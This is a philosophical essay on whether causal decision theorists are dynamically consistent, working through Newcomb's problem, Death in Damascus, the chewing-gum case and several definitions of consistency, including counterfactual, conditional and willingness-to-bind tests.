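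When a follower of EDT chooses an ice cream, she expects $900,000 if she eats chocolate and $101,000 if she eats vanilla, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment at that stage is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She could defend herself by pointing out that the same decision provides different evidence at different times, just as the causal decision theorist points out that it has different effects. Yudkowsky thinks only the outcomes should count, which would make both of them inconsistent.

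He acknowledges that he has not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone. A causal decision theorist has reason to object, because the test compares what early and late deciders receive regardless of whether their decisions cause it, and she thinks decisions should be based on what they cause.

### Reflective consistency and sure loss

Yudkowsky distinguishes dynamic consistency from reflective consistency. A way of deciding is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she used a different one. A causal decision theorist who wants to become a one-boxer is such an agent. Yudkowsky accepts that causal decision theorists may deny being dynamically inconsistent, since they do not reverse a preference between two outcomes or two gambles, but he has no doubt that they are reflectively inconsistent.

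Yudkowsky does not regard reflective inconsistency as irrational in every case. Suppose a superintelligence offers an agent box A, containing $1,000, or box B, containing $2,000. It can read her thoughts, and it will kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet without considering the consequences. She would have excellent reason to change how she decides, if she could. He doesn't think this counts against expected utility theory, because the superintelligence rewards a method of deciding and not the decision itself. He argues that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor's behavior depends only on which boxes she takes.

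Freedom from sure loss is another separate property. An agent lacks it if she would accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off whatever happens. Yudkowsky shows how this could happen to the person who plans to gamble for $2,500 and then prefers the certain $2,400. Suppose a switch determines which she will get, and it starts on the certain money. She pays a penny to move it to the gamble before chance decides whether the game continues. If the game continues, she pays another penny to move the switch back, so she has spent two cents to end up where she started. If the game stops early, she has wasted one cent.

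A sophisticated chooser with the same preferences could foresee the second payment and refuse to make the first, so a reversal need not lead to a loss. Someone whose preferences never change can also face a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who always prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He starts with C and $100, pays a dollar for each of three trades, and ends up with C and $97.

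A causal decision theorist buys the one-boxing drug only if she expects to end up with more money than if she turned it down, so her position differs from Alex's.

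## The counterfactual definition: would the earlier self change the later choice?

One way to fill the gap in the general definition is to have the earlier self suppose each later act by intervention. E₀ and E₂ are the agent's expectations at t0 and t2, and A is her choice at t2. Under the counterfactual definition, she is dynamically consistent if the act a that maximises E₀[U | do(A = a)] also maximises E₂[U | do(A = a)].

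Suppose a causal decision theorist has no drug or contract available at t0. She expects to take both boxes at t2 and expects the predictor to foresee this, so she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the million is there.

E₀[U | do(one-box)] = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

E₀[U | do(two-box)] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She learns nothing by t2 that changes these figures, and she takes both boxes. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at both times, so CDT passes. Yet at t0 she would pay up to $979,000 for the one-boxing drug.

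### Why one-boxing is worth so little to the earlier self

One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 for her if the drug causes it and $10,000 if she intervenes on the later choice, although she takes only the opaque box in both cases. The drug changes her disposition before the predictor reads it. The intervention deletes the arrow from her disposition to her choice, so she is imagining a person with a two-boxing disposition who takes one box anyway. The predictor reads that disposition and probably leaves the box empty.

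An intervention changes only what the altered variable causes, and a choice at t2 does not cause a prediction at t1. So when the agent supposes at t0 that she one-boxes at t2, she holds the prediction fixed, even though the predictor has not yet made it. She also holds her own earlier acts fixed. In his proofs about dynamic consistency, Schwarz assumes that supposing a later act leaves earlier acts unchanged. If she turned down the drug at t0, she still turned it down when she supposes that she one-boxes at t2.

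An experiment could measure the same quantity. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one could in principle estimate the effect of an act by finding people similar to the agent, assigning them acts at random and recording what they receive. The predictor must be unable to foresee the assignments. Among people with the same disposition, whether to one-box or to two-box, those assigned one box would average $1,000 less than those assigned both. The $980,000 benefit of the one-boxing disposition would appear only when comparing people with different dispositions, and the drug would change the agent's disposition from two-boxing to one-boxing.

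The figure for two-boxing is also what she expects from staying free. This follows from what Sjölander calls consistency (unrelated to dynamic consistency), the property that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. She was going to take both boxes, so an intervention that makes her take both leaves everything as it was.

### Whether she would intervene on her later self

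Whatever a causal decision theorist expects to do, she wants her later act to be two-boxing, provided that only the act changes. If she already expects to take both boxes, she would leave her later choice alone. Suppose that at t0 someone offers to install a device that the predictor cannot detect and that will make her take only the opaque box at t2. She expects the device to lose her $1,000, so she would pay up to that amount to avoid it. If she had already taken the one-boxing drug, she would pay up to $1,000 for the opposite device, which would make her take both boxes after the predictor had read her new disposition.

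In her real deliberation at t0, however, she has no such device, and she does not intervene on the later choice at all. She intervenes on what she can do now and predicts what she will do later. If B stands for her present act, which is either to bind herself or to stay free, she calculates:

E₀[U | do(B = b)] = Σ P₀(A = a | do(B = b)) × E₀[U | do(B = b), A = a]

The sum runs over the two later choices, weighting each by the probability that she will make it, given what she does now. This gives the values already calculated, $11,000 for staying free and $990,000 for taking the drug.

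Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends this treatment of later choices. Schwarz argues that an agent directly controls only her present act and should treat her future acts like another person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar and common view that the principle of maximising utility applies only to options the agent can adopt immediately and at will.

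This gives critics of the counterfactual definition an objection. Causal decision theorists suppose acts by intervention because they want to know what the agent's options would bring about. But at t0, her choice at t2 is something she predicts, like the weather, rather than one of her options. It is therefore not obvious why she should intervene on it when she ranks the later acts.

A defender can reply that people have preferences about many things they do not control. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz distinguishes a causal notion of preference from an evidential one, depending on which kind of expected utility we use, and finds both useful. The causal notion makes sense for a later act because we can describe an offer that such a preference would govern, the device that guides her hand. This reply shows that the definition measures a real attitude. But the drug is a different offer,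 and we can infer very little about what she would pay for it from her attitude to the device.

### When causal decision theory passes

Her two selves agree in Newcomb's problem because of its payoffs, and they need not agree elsewhere. Take two later acts, a and b, and let K again stand for a way things might be that the later act cannot influence. Let D(K) be the advantage of a over b if K is the case, so that D(K) = U(K and a) − U(K and b). Suppose that between t0 and t2 the agent learns some fact E and updates on it, while her utilities stay the same. If she ranks the acts by intervention, then:

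At t0, a is better than b if Σ P₀(K) × D(K) > 0

At t2, a is better than b if Σ P₀(K | E) × D(K) > 0

The ranking cannot reverse if E is irrelevant to K, because the two sums are then the same. It also cannot reverse if a is better than b in every K, because the sum is then positive whatever the probabilities. Two-boxing satisfies this second condition, called dominance, in Newcomb's problem.

Dominance matters because E can include facts about the agent's own behaviour. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she revises her beliefs about what the predictor did, which changes the value of her options. Decision theorists call this decision dependence. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, notes that it occurs even in Newcomb's problem. Both options look worse to her as she becomes surer that she will two-box, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. Fusco credits Joyce with observing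 that Newcomb's problem is unusual in this respect.

Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, lacks this protection. A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for him. Death follows an appointment book he filled in weeks ago, which almost certainly lists the city the traveller will choose. The traveller cannot change the entry, but he will survive if he goes to the city that isn't in the book. In Fusco's version, survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the journey to either city doesn't change these values.

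EU(Aleppo) = 10 × P(the book names Damascus) ≈ 10 × P(he goes to Damascus)

EU(Damascus) = 10 × P(the book names Aleppo) ≈ 10 × P(he goes to Aleppo)

The more confident he is that he will go to a city, the worse that city looks.

| Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |

Fusco's traveller starts in the top row, where Aleppo looks better. He begins to walk towards Aleppo, takes this as evidence that he will end up there, and so moves down the table. By the bottom row, he would much rather be on the road to Damascus. His tastes haven't changed, and he has used interventions to evaluate his options throughout.

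This counts as dynamic inconsistency if an agent may learn how she has acted so far, as the general definition allowed. CDT then fails the counterfactual definition. If we instead required that she learn only what she was already certain of, the case would fall outside the definition, because a traveller who was certain from the start that he would go to Aleppo would have preferred Damascus from the start. Even on the looser reading, the traveller has not updated badly, since he could have worked out in the top row that he would prefer Damascus if he found himself walking to Aleppo.

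More careful deliberation doesn't remove the instability. In a model that Fusco takes from Skyrms, an agent compares each option with the average value of his options, weighted by how likely he is to choose them, and becomes more inclined towards those that are better than average. In the top row the average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Aleppo's value is higher, so the traveller becomes more inclined to go there until he reaches the middle row, where the cities are equally good. If he does this before t0, he will have no preference to reverse, but as soon as he sets out for one city he will start to prefer the other.

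The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would have a stable option if he could choose by tossing a coin whose result Death could not foresee. Suppose he thinks the book is equally likely to name either city if he uses the coin. If the coin then sends him to Aleppo, he learns nothing about which city the book names, so both cities are still worth 5 to him.

Decision dependence can also produce a reversal that the agent welcomes. Fusco describes an agent in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. If the agent is 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. If she gets on the bus anyway and becomes 90% confident that she is going, going is worth $13.50 and staying is worth $1, so she now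 prefers the act she is already carrying out.

Binding has value here too, since before the prediction this agent could gain about $5 by binding herself to go to Secaucus instead of staying. But if she expects to stay, her causal ranking of the later acts puts staying first. As in Newcomb's problem, that ranking leaves out the effect of binding on the predictor.

### An argument from better information

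Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* offers a principle that would support the earlier self's preference for two-boxing in a different way. Schwarz holds that if an agent prefers one option to another on every possible answer to some question, she should prefer it without knowing the answer. This is the general form of the argument from the imaginary friend who knows what is in the opaque box. The principle also applies at t0, because the agent already knows that she would want her later self to take both boxes whatever the predictor put there.

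Schwarz connects the principle with dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent chooses option A, learns the answer to the question and can then pay a small fee to switch to option B. If she violates the principle, her favorite plan may at first be to choose A and keep it, even though she knows she will pay to switch whatever she learns. EDT violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails if preferring an option means regarding it as better news, but he finds the principle very plausible if preferring an option means regarding it as more worth choosing.

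Ahmed intends the following case as a counterexample. The day before a battle, a soldier can spend his money on a suit of armour or on drink. He values his life far more than the drink, so he should buy the armour. But suppose a time traveller first tells him whether he will survive. If he will die, the armour seems a waste of money, and if he will live, he doesn't seem to need it. He would then prefer the drink whichever answer he hears, although he should prefer the armour while he doesn't know.

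Schwarz replies that the bad news would leave the soldier's preference unstable, as in Death in Damascus, rather than settled on drink. If he learned that he was going to die and decided against the armour, he should think it quite likely that he would die in an attack the armour would have stopped, and he would wish he had bought it. If he decided to buy it, he would expect to die wearing it and would wish he had bought the drink. Schwarz suspects that intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem, which would make the example of little use against a two-boxer. That seems right, but the same division limits the principle's value as an argument for two-boxing, since a committed one-boxer can reject the principle. Schwarz also gives no proof that CDT always satisfies it.

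### Late divergence from the actual past

Some readers may still doubt that an agent who would pay $979,000 to bind herself agrees with her later self. Perhaps the definition uses the wrong kind of counterfactual. In ordinary speech, we might say about a two-boxer who found the opaque box empty, "If she had taken only that box, she would have got nothing." But we might also say, "If she had taken only that box, she would have been a different sort of person, and the million would have been there."

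Lewis's account of counterfactuals supports the first statement. In 1979 he argued that when we suppose a different act, we normally keep the past as it was until shortly before the act. A small departure from what actually happened then brings the act about, and events follow the laws of nature from there. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* defines CDT with the same kind of counterfactual.

At t0, the earlier self can apply this to a future choice. She imagines the future she expects, in which she is disposed to two-box at t1 and the opaque box is probably empty, and lets it diverge just before t2. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Robert Stalnaker reached the same verdict in a 1972 letter to Lewis, proposing to use the probability of the conditional "if she were to take one box, the predictor would have expected one-boxing". Her act does not affect the prediction,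 so this equals the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, which is about 1% for a two-boxer.

Late divergence therefore reproduces the counterfactual definition, and the mismatch with binding remains. An earlier divergence could give a different answer. If the imagined history departs from the expected one before t1, and the agent acquires a one-boxing disposition in time for the predictor to read it, one-boxing is worth $990,000. But she is then evaluating a change of character together with the act that follows from it, and the whole gain comes from the change of character.

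The definition does not depend on Lewis being right about how English speakers use counterfactuals. Gallow explains that Lewis relied on the standard reading of ordinary counterfactuals, while Skyrms was wary of their ambiguity. Skyrms stipulated that his own counterfactuals hold fixed everything the choice does not cause. Theorists who use the do-notation make the same stipulation.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

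The second statement about the two-boxer is a backtracking counterfactual, which reasons from a supposed act back to what would have had to come before it. Horgan (1981) used backtracking to defend one-boxing in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*. On this reading, if the agent were to take one box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, and she would be rich. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

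If the earlier self backtracks and the later self intervenes, their rankings conflict. But this conflict would arise even for an agent who never changed her mind, because her two selves use different methods to work out what would happen if she one-boxed. If both selves backtrack, they agree on one-boxing, and the agent no longer follows CDT.

Backtracking is not a reliable guide at t0, even though it gives one-boxing the same value as the drug does in Newcomb's problem. It evaluates an act together with the history that would normally lead to it, and binding may bring about the act without that history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a person on the edge of a cliff should not suppose that if she jumped, she would be wearing a parachute. The same applies to an earlier self. Suppose a woman knows that she would never willingly jump without a parachute. The day before a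 walk along the cliffs, she can reason that if she were to jump tomorrow, she would have packed one and would enjoy the fall. But taking a drug that made her jump would be a terrible mistake, because it would not cause her to pack a parachute.

### Intervening on the decision rule

A third proposal also uses intervention, but on a different variable. MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, such as the choice or the prediction. The mechanism variable determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor responds to the way the agent decides. The rule corresponds to the disposition discussed so far.

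Intervening on the agent's rule can change both her choice and the prediction, while intervening on the choice alone does not change the prediction. If she intervenes on her rule at t0, one-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These are also the values of taking the drug and staying free, respectively. Here the values match for a causal reason, since the drug works by changing the rule.

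| What the earlier self supposes | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Why the prediction does or doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different act, by intervention or late divergence | $10,000 | $11,000 | The act does not cause it |
| A different act, with backtracking | $990,000 | $11,000 | She infers a different past from the act |
| A different decision rule, by intervention | $990,000 | $11,000 | The rule causes it |

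Intervening on the rule explains why she wants to bind herself, but it does not fix the definition, which was about how she ranks the acts available at t2. In a variant with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Before the prediction, she wants a rule that makes her leave the $1,000. Once she sees the million, she knows she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. She can consistently think that the rule was worth having and that following it now would cost her $1,000.

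If the later self also evaluates rules, she one-boxes, and her earlier and later rankings agree. MacDermott and colleagues classify this as functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers choose as they would want every instance of their decision procedure to choose. Its supporters count stability among its attractions, and Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that it handles cases like Death in Damascus better than CDT. If the traveller intervenes on his rule, Death's appointment book changes with it. Either city is then worth about 0 to him, however likely he thinks he is to go there, so his ranking cannot reverse as he walks. This stability is an advantage, but it doesn't improve his chances of survival.

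Evaluating rules also raises the question of what else changes when the rule changes. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the agent intervenes on the physical result of compiling her own code, only her own behaviour changes, and she defects. If she intervenes on how that code compiles everywhere, her opponent's behaviour changes too, and she cooperates. FDT uses the second, logical intervention. Newcomb's problem does not require choosing between the two interventions, because the predictor reads the agent, so her rule has an ordinary causal influence on the prediction.

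Some causal decision theorists think they can adopt the wider view without changing theories. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that CDT itself supports one-boxing if the agent's model of her situation includes how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. If he is right, she can count the effects of the state that produces her choice, including its effect on the predictor. An ordinary causal decision theorist already counts these effects at t0, because she can still change that state before the predictor reads it. They disagree about t2, when the predictor has finished and the agent can change only which boxes she takes. Spohn's agent still counts the earlier effects of her state, so she takes one box and doesn't need the drug.

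## The conditional definition and the cases where it goes wrong

The earlier self can also treat the later choice as news. Under the conditional definition, an agent is dynamically consistent if she chooses at t2 the act a that maximises E₀[U | A = a]. At t0, she compares the utility she would expect if she learned that she was going to take one box with the utility she would expect if she learned that she was going to take both.

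Suppose the predictor has not yet examined her and its 99% accuracy applies to her as it does to everyone else. Her values at t0 are then the ones that EDT assigns at t2:

E₀[U | A = one-box] = $990,000

E₀[U | A = two-box] = $11,000

One-boxing is better news than two-boxing by $979,000, but a causal decision theorist still takes both boxes at t2. CDT therefore does not satisfy the conditional definition, although it satisfies the counterfactual one.

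These are also the values of taking the one-boxing drug and of staying free, so the difference between them is the most she would pay for the drug. Some people in online discussions prefer the conditional definition for this reason. They accept that a causal decision theorist does not want to change her later act by itself, but they find it odd to call her consistent when she would precommit to the opposite act. The conditional definition also handles ordinary cases of impatience as well as the other definition does, since both give the same ranking there.

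### Conditioning on a forecast

A causal decision theorist can rank her later acts by conditional expectation without adopting EDT, because CDT only specifies how to suppose the acts she is choosing among, and at t0 she is not yet choosing boxes. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the rule for supposing a candidate act from the rule that relates choices at different times. According to the post, Joyce showed that CDT and EDT share one expected-utility formula and differ only in how they suppose an act. His result does not settle how to use either kind of supposition when decisions come in a sequence.

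If she treats her future acts like another person's, as Schwarz recommends in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, she has to forecast them and condition on the forecast. The traveller in Death in Damascus has to do this too. Suppose he is equally likely to go to Aleppo or Damascus. When he intervenes on his choice, each city is worth 5 to him, halfway between death at 0 and survival at 10. But he should expect to die, since Death's book almost certainly names whichever city he ends up in. A charm that made Death spare him would therefore be worth nearly 10. The charm is also worth nearly 10 under CDT, because he is deciding whether to buy it, and he predicts that without it he will go to one of the cities and meet Death there. If he used the figure of 5 as his forecast, he would undervalue the charm by about half.

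So a causal decision theorist can calculate the $990,000 without abandoning her theory, but it is less clear whether it should count as her earlier self's preference. In Schwarz's terms, she prefers one-boxing evidentially, because things are better if she one-boxes, and she prefers two-boxing causally, because things would be better if she two-boxed. She has both preferences at t0 and still has both at t2, since even just before she reaches for the boxes, it would be very good news to learn that she was about to take only one. The conflict that the conditional definition detects can therefore exist without any time passing.

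A defender can answer that she is forecasting the choice at t0 and making it at t2, so it is natural to use a different kind of supposition at each time. This explains where the two rankings come from. But if she learns nothing relevant between t0 and t2, her conditional expectations stay the same, and the act that ranks first at t0 is also the act that EDT recommends at t2. She then satisfies the conditional definition exactly when she chooses as EDT recommends, and she could fairly complain that the definition counts her as inconsistent merely for not following the rival theory.

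Some philosophers think that people who are deliberating should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past, a suggestion Schwarz mentions in *A dutch book against CDT?*. That view would complicate this result. A follower of EDT who accepted it would take both boxes, since her choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the opaque one. But at t0 she isn't deliberating about the boxes, so one-boxing would still be good news, and she would fail the conditional definition too. In her case the trouble would lie in her beliefs, because her probability that the box is full if she one-boxes would have changed between t0 and t2 without her learning anything.

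### Acts that have no chance of happening

A conditional expectation is normally a ratio. To calculate E₀[U | A = one-box], the agent multiplies the utility of each possibility in which she one-boxes by its probability, adds up the results, and divides by the total probability that she one-boxes. If she is certain that she will follow CDT, that total is zero and the ratio is undefined. The conditional definition then gives two-boxing a value of $11,000 but gives one-boxing no value to compare it with. Schwarz raises a similar difficulty for EDT when he considers someone who knows all the facts, including what she will do. The counterfactual definition avoids the undefined ratio because a causal model assigns a value to one-boxing even if she is certain not to one-box.

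One response is that hardly anyone is certain of her own future choices. CDT is a standard for judging choices, so it applies to people who may fail to live up to it. Even a committed causal decision theorist may not have worked out in advance what the theory recommends. The ratio is defined as long as one-boxing has a nonzero probability.

But the value of a very unlikely act depends heavily on how it would come about. Diffractor, a commenter on LessWrong, gives the example of an agent who can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10. She will almost certainly go left unless a cosmic ray hits her and disrupts her choice, and being hit would lower her payoff by another 1,000. If we intervene to make her go right, going right is worth −10. If we instead learn that she went right, a cosmic ray probably hit her, so going right is worth about −1,010. Most of that loss comes from the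 cosmic ray and has little to do with the merits of the path.

The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose the agent is nearly sure she has a two-boxing disposition. She might still take only one box, either because she was wrong about her disposition or because of a slip that no examination of her character would reveal, such as failing to notice the second box. Let f be the probability that she had a one-boxing disposition at t1, given that she takes one box.

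E₀[U | A = one-box] = 990,000f + 10,000(1 − f) = 10,000 + 980,000f

This is the formula for the value of the drug, with f in place of r, the chance that the binding reaches the predictor. One-boxing is better news than two-boxing if f is above about 0.1%. If she is certain that she is disposed to two-box, f is zero and one-boxing is worth $10,000, the same as under the counterfactual definition.

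The figure of $990,000 therefore depends on stipulating that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and that this rate applies to her. We could treat the 99% as basic instead of deriving it from a ratio of probabilities, and one-boxing would then have a value even at probability zero. But someone who knows that she will follow CDT seems to be like Neal's philosophy student, who knows something about herself that makes the general statistics a poor guide to her own case.

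None of these questions arise when she works out the value of taking the drug. If she takes it, she is certain to one-box, so she can work out what follows without conditioning on an act she never expects to perform. The conditional value of one-boxing equals the value of binding only if f equals r. Both are 1 in the standard case, but they can differ, because f depends on how she would come to take one box without the drug, while r depends on when and how the predictor examines her.

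### When the prediction comes first

Nothing so far shows that the conditional definition gives a wrong answer in the standard problem. To test the definition, we need a case in which one-boxing is still excellent news but the agent doesn't want to bind herself, since that wish was supposed to support the definition. Meacham describes such a case, in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. He uses the case to argue that even an agent who can bind herself may end up poor if she follows CDT.

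Let t0 be any time in her adult life, and let the predictor be as accurate as before. If she learned that she was going to take one box, she would still be 99% confident of the million, so the conditional values are still $990,000 and $11,000. But the drug can no longer affect what is in the box. Binding herself is worth $10,000 and staying free is worth $11,000, so she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the drug. Under the conditional definition she is as inconsistent as she was when the prediction was still to come, with the same $979,000 gap between the two acts. Yet she would not change her later choice if she could. She cannot affect whether the million is in the box at t0 any more than she can at t2, so if someone asked her at t0 to choose on her later self's behalf, she would take both boxes.

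Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a similar case, in which a computer program that follows CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem and can write a successor that will face it instead. The successor it writes takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but takes both if the predictor examined the original program and inferred from it how the successor would behave. The original writes this exception because it calculates that the exception gains $1,000 whenever the predictor finished its work before the rewriting. Any programs that the successor writes will also treat the moment of the original rewriting as special.

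The two predictors can be equally accurate about the successor, so one-boxing can be equally good news in both cases. The cases differ in whether the rewriting affects the prediction. Conditional probabilities show only that one-boxing and the million tend to occur together, not whether there is any causal influence or which way it runs.

The contrast is just as clear if the agent is unsure when the prediction happens. Her expected gain from binding herself rises with the chance that doing so affects the prediction, but the difference in conditional expected payoff between the two acts stays at $979,000.

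### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

The conditional definition also goes wrong in cases without a predictor. Yudkowsky imagines a medical study in which people who chew gum are far more likely than others to die of throat abscesses before age 50. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, that makes people want gum and leaves them vulnerable to abscesses. Chewing itself helps, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria responsible.

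| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Yudkowsky gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, which don't quite fit this table, since no group of chewers could have a death rate above 89%. We can get consistent figures by supposing that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene. A person who learns at t0 that she will or won't chew gum then has these chances of surviving:

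P₀(survive | chew) = 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 19.1%

P₀(survive | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 80.2%

Abstaining is much better news than chewing. But a causal decision theorist expects to chew, so she thinks there is a 90% chance that she has the gene. A drug that put her off gum wouldn't change that probability.

P₀(survive | do(bind to abstain)) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 9.8%

P₀(survive | do(stay free)) = 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 19.1%

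The drug would roughly halve her chance of survival. As Yudkowsky points out, she has no reason to precommit to avoiding gum. She is still inconsistent under the conditional definition, because she ranks abstaining first at t0 and chews at t2.

The tickle defence of EDT would correct the definition's verdict in the gum case, but it may also change the verdict in Newcomb's problem. According to the defence, someone who has noticed her craving for gum already has the evidence about her genes, so chewing tells her nothing more. Chewing would then rank higher in the conditional ranking too, and she would pass the definition's test. But people who accept this defence generally think it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who knows her own disposition learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. If the defence works in both cases, the conditional definition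 no longer counts CDT as inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, the case that made the definition attractive.

Yudkowsky introduced the gum case for a different purpose, to answer a challenge from Nozick. Nozick had asked one-boxers to explain why people should follow dominance reasoning in medical cases of this kind but not in Newcomb's problem, and Gibbard and Harper had treated the two as having the same structure. Yudkowsky replied that the structures must differ, because a causal decision theorist would precommit in Newcomb's problem but not in the gum case.

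This reply needs some care, because the earlier-prediction case shows that the wish to precommit also disappears from Newcomb's problem if the predictor has already made the prediction. The two problems still differ because the predictor responds to the agent's disposition, so changing it early enough can change the prediction. Changing the disposition to chew cannot change the gene, however early she does it, because the gene is a cause of that disposition.

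Yudkowsky also gave two such problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them would take one box. In Newcomb's Soda, which has the same structure as the gum case, all three settled on vanilla ice cream, as CDT recommends. He admired their answers because they would precommit to the same acts they would choose on the spot. Four friends are very weak evidence about people in general, but their answers show that someone can one-box without ranking every act by how good the news of it would be.

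### Holding the settled past fixed

A natural repair is to stop the earlier self from treating her later act as news about things that are already beyond her influence. Let K₀ stand for a way that such things might be at t0. She could use her present probabilities for each K₀ and condition on the later act only within it:

Σ P₀(K₀) × E₀[U | K₀ and A = a]

If the prediction has already been made, K₀ settles what is in the box, and the value of one-boxing falls to $10,000. In the gum case, K₀ settles whether she has the gene, and her chance of survival if she abstains falls to 9.8%. If the prediction has not yet been made, K₀ does not settle what is in the box, so one-boxing can keep its value of $990,000, provided that taking one box would show that she had acquired the disposition in time.

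The repaired definition matches the wish to bind in all three cases, but the woman who plans to walk along the cliffs is a counterexample. On the day before the walk, she hasn't yet packed a parachute, so K₀ does not settle whether she will have one. Learning that she was going to jump would still be good news, because she never willingly jumps without a parachute, but she would have excellent reason to refuse the drug that would make her jump. An act can therefore be good news without being good to bring about, even when all the relevant facts lie in the future.

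### The willingness-to-bind test

We could avoid these difficulties by asking directly what the earlier self would do if she were offered a way to bind herself. Under the willingness-to-bind test, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if she would give something up at t0 to fix a later act other than the one she expects to choose. For a causal decision theorist, this means that for some such act a:

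E₀[U | do(bind to a)] > E₀[U | do(stay free)]

The comparison should leave out any reward or penalty for the binding itself, such as a $10 fee for taking part. The names of the test and the two definitions are not standard terms.

A causal decision theorist fails the test if the prediction comes after t0, since binding herself is worth $979,000 more than staying free. She passes if the prediction comes earlier, and also in the gum case. The test doesn't require her to condition on an act she is sure she won't perform.

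The conditional definition also misses some wishes to bind. Meacham discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes whatever she sees. At t0 she also ranks two-boxing first, both for the case where she sees the million and for the case where she doesn't, so she passes the conditional definition. But before the prediction she would want to bind herself to take only one box, and binding is worth as much to her as to a causal decision theorist in the standard problem. A wish to bind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failing the conditional definition.

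The test succeeds, but it makes it trivial to answer whether the wish to bind reveals a conflict between the earlier and later selves. If we define such a conflict as a wish to bind, the answer is yes, but we learn nothing about the wish. To say that a causal decision theorist pays for the drug because she is inconsistent in this sense is only to say that she pays for it because she would pay for it.

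The test also groups together people who want to bind themselves for very different reasons. Yudkowsky describes a game from McClennen in which one player, Row, moves before the other, Column. We can think of Row as either trusting Column or guarding against him, and of Column as then either cooperating with Row or exploiting him.

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
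| Row guards | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and guards, so each gets 2. If Column could bind himself to cooperate and let Row know it, Row would trust him and Column would get 3. He would still gain if binding himself lowered his payoff by 0.2. He therefore fails the willingness-to-bind test, although he prefers exploiting to cooperating at every stage of the game and would never need to resist a temptation he disapproves of.

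Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that the Sirens cannot lure him to his death, also fails the willingness-to-bind test. So does a drinker in Meacham's paper who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that he will give in and drink if he goes. He would do best to go and stay sober, and he would value a way to make sure he did. His problem is that he expects to do something his own theory of choice condemns. Meacham sets such people aside when he asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself, because their wishes don't count against the theory, but the willingness-to-bind test doesn't exclude them.

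Passing the test can also be misleading. Schwarz describes a sequence of choices in which an agent should decline the power to bind her later choices because the predictor gives worse options to people who have it. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether she approves of what she will later do.

We can separate some of these motives by supposing that nobody else can detect the binding. A secret device would be just as useful to Ulysses, because the Sirens' song threatens him only by changing what he will do. It would hurt Column, because Row would guard as before and Column would get 1 instead of 2. The causal decision theorist is in Column's position, since a device the predictor could not detect would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

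Wanting a secret device amounts to wanting to change the later act and nothing else, which is what the counterfactual definition measures. The drug is also valuable because of its effect on the predictor.

Gain from binding = effect of changing the act + effect of changing the prediction

$979,000 = −$1,000 + $980,000

If the prediction came before t0, the second term is zero and only the loss remains. In the gum case, the first term is also a loss, because it lowers her chance of survival by 9.3 percentage points, and there is no second term because binding cannot change the gene. This breakdown explains why an agent wants to bind, while the willingness-to-bind test only records that she does. The conditional definition seemed to explain this too because, in the standard problem, the news that she will take one box is evidence of the same change in the prediction that the drug would cause.

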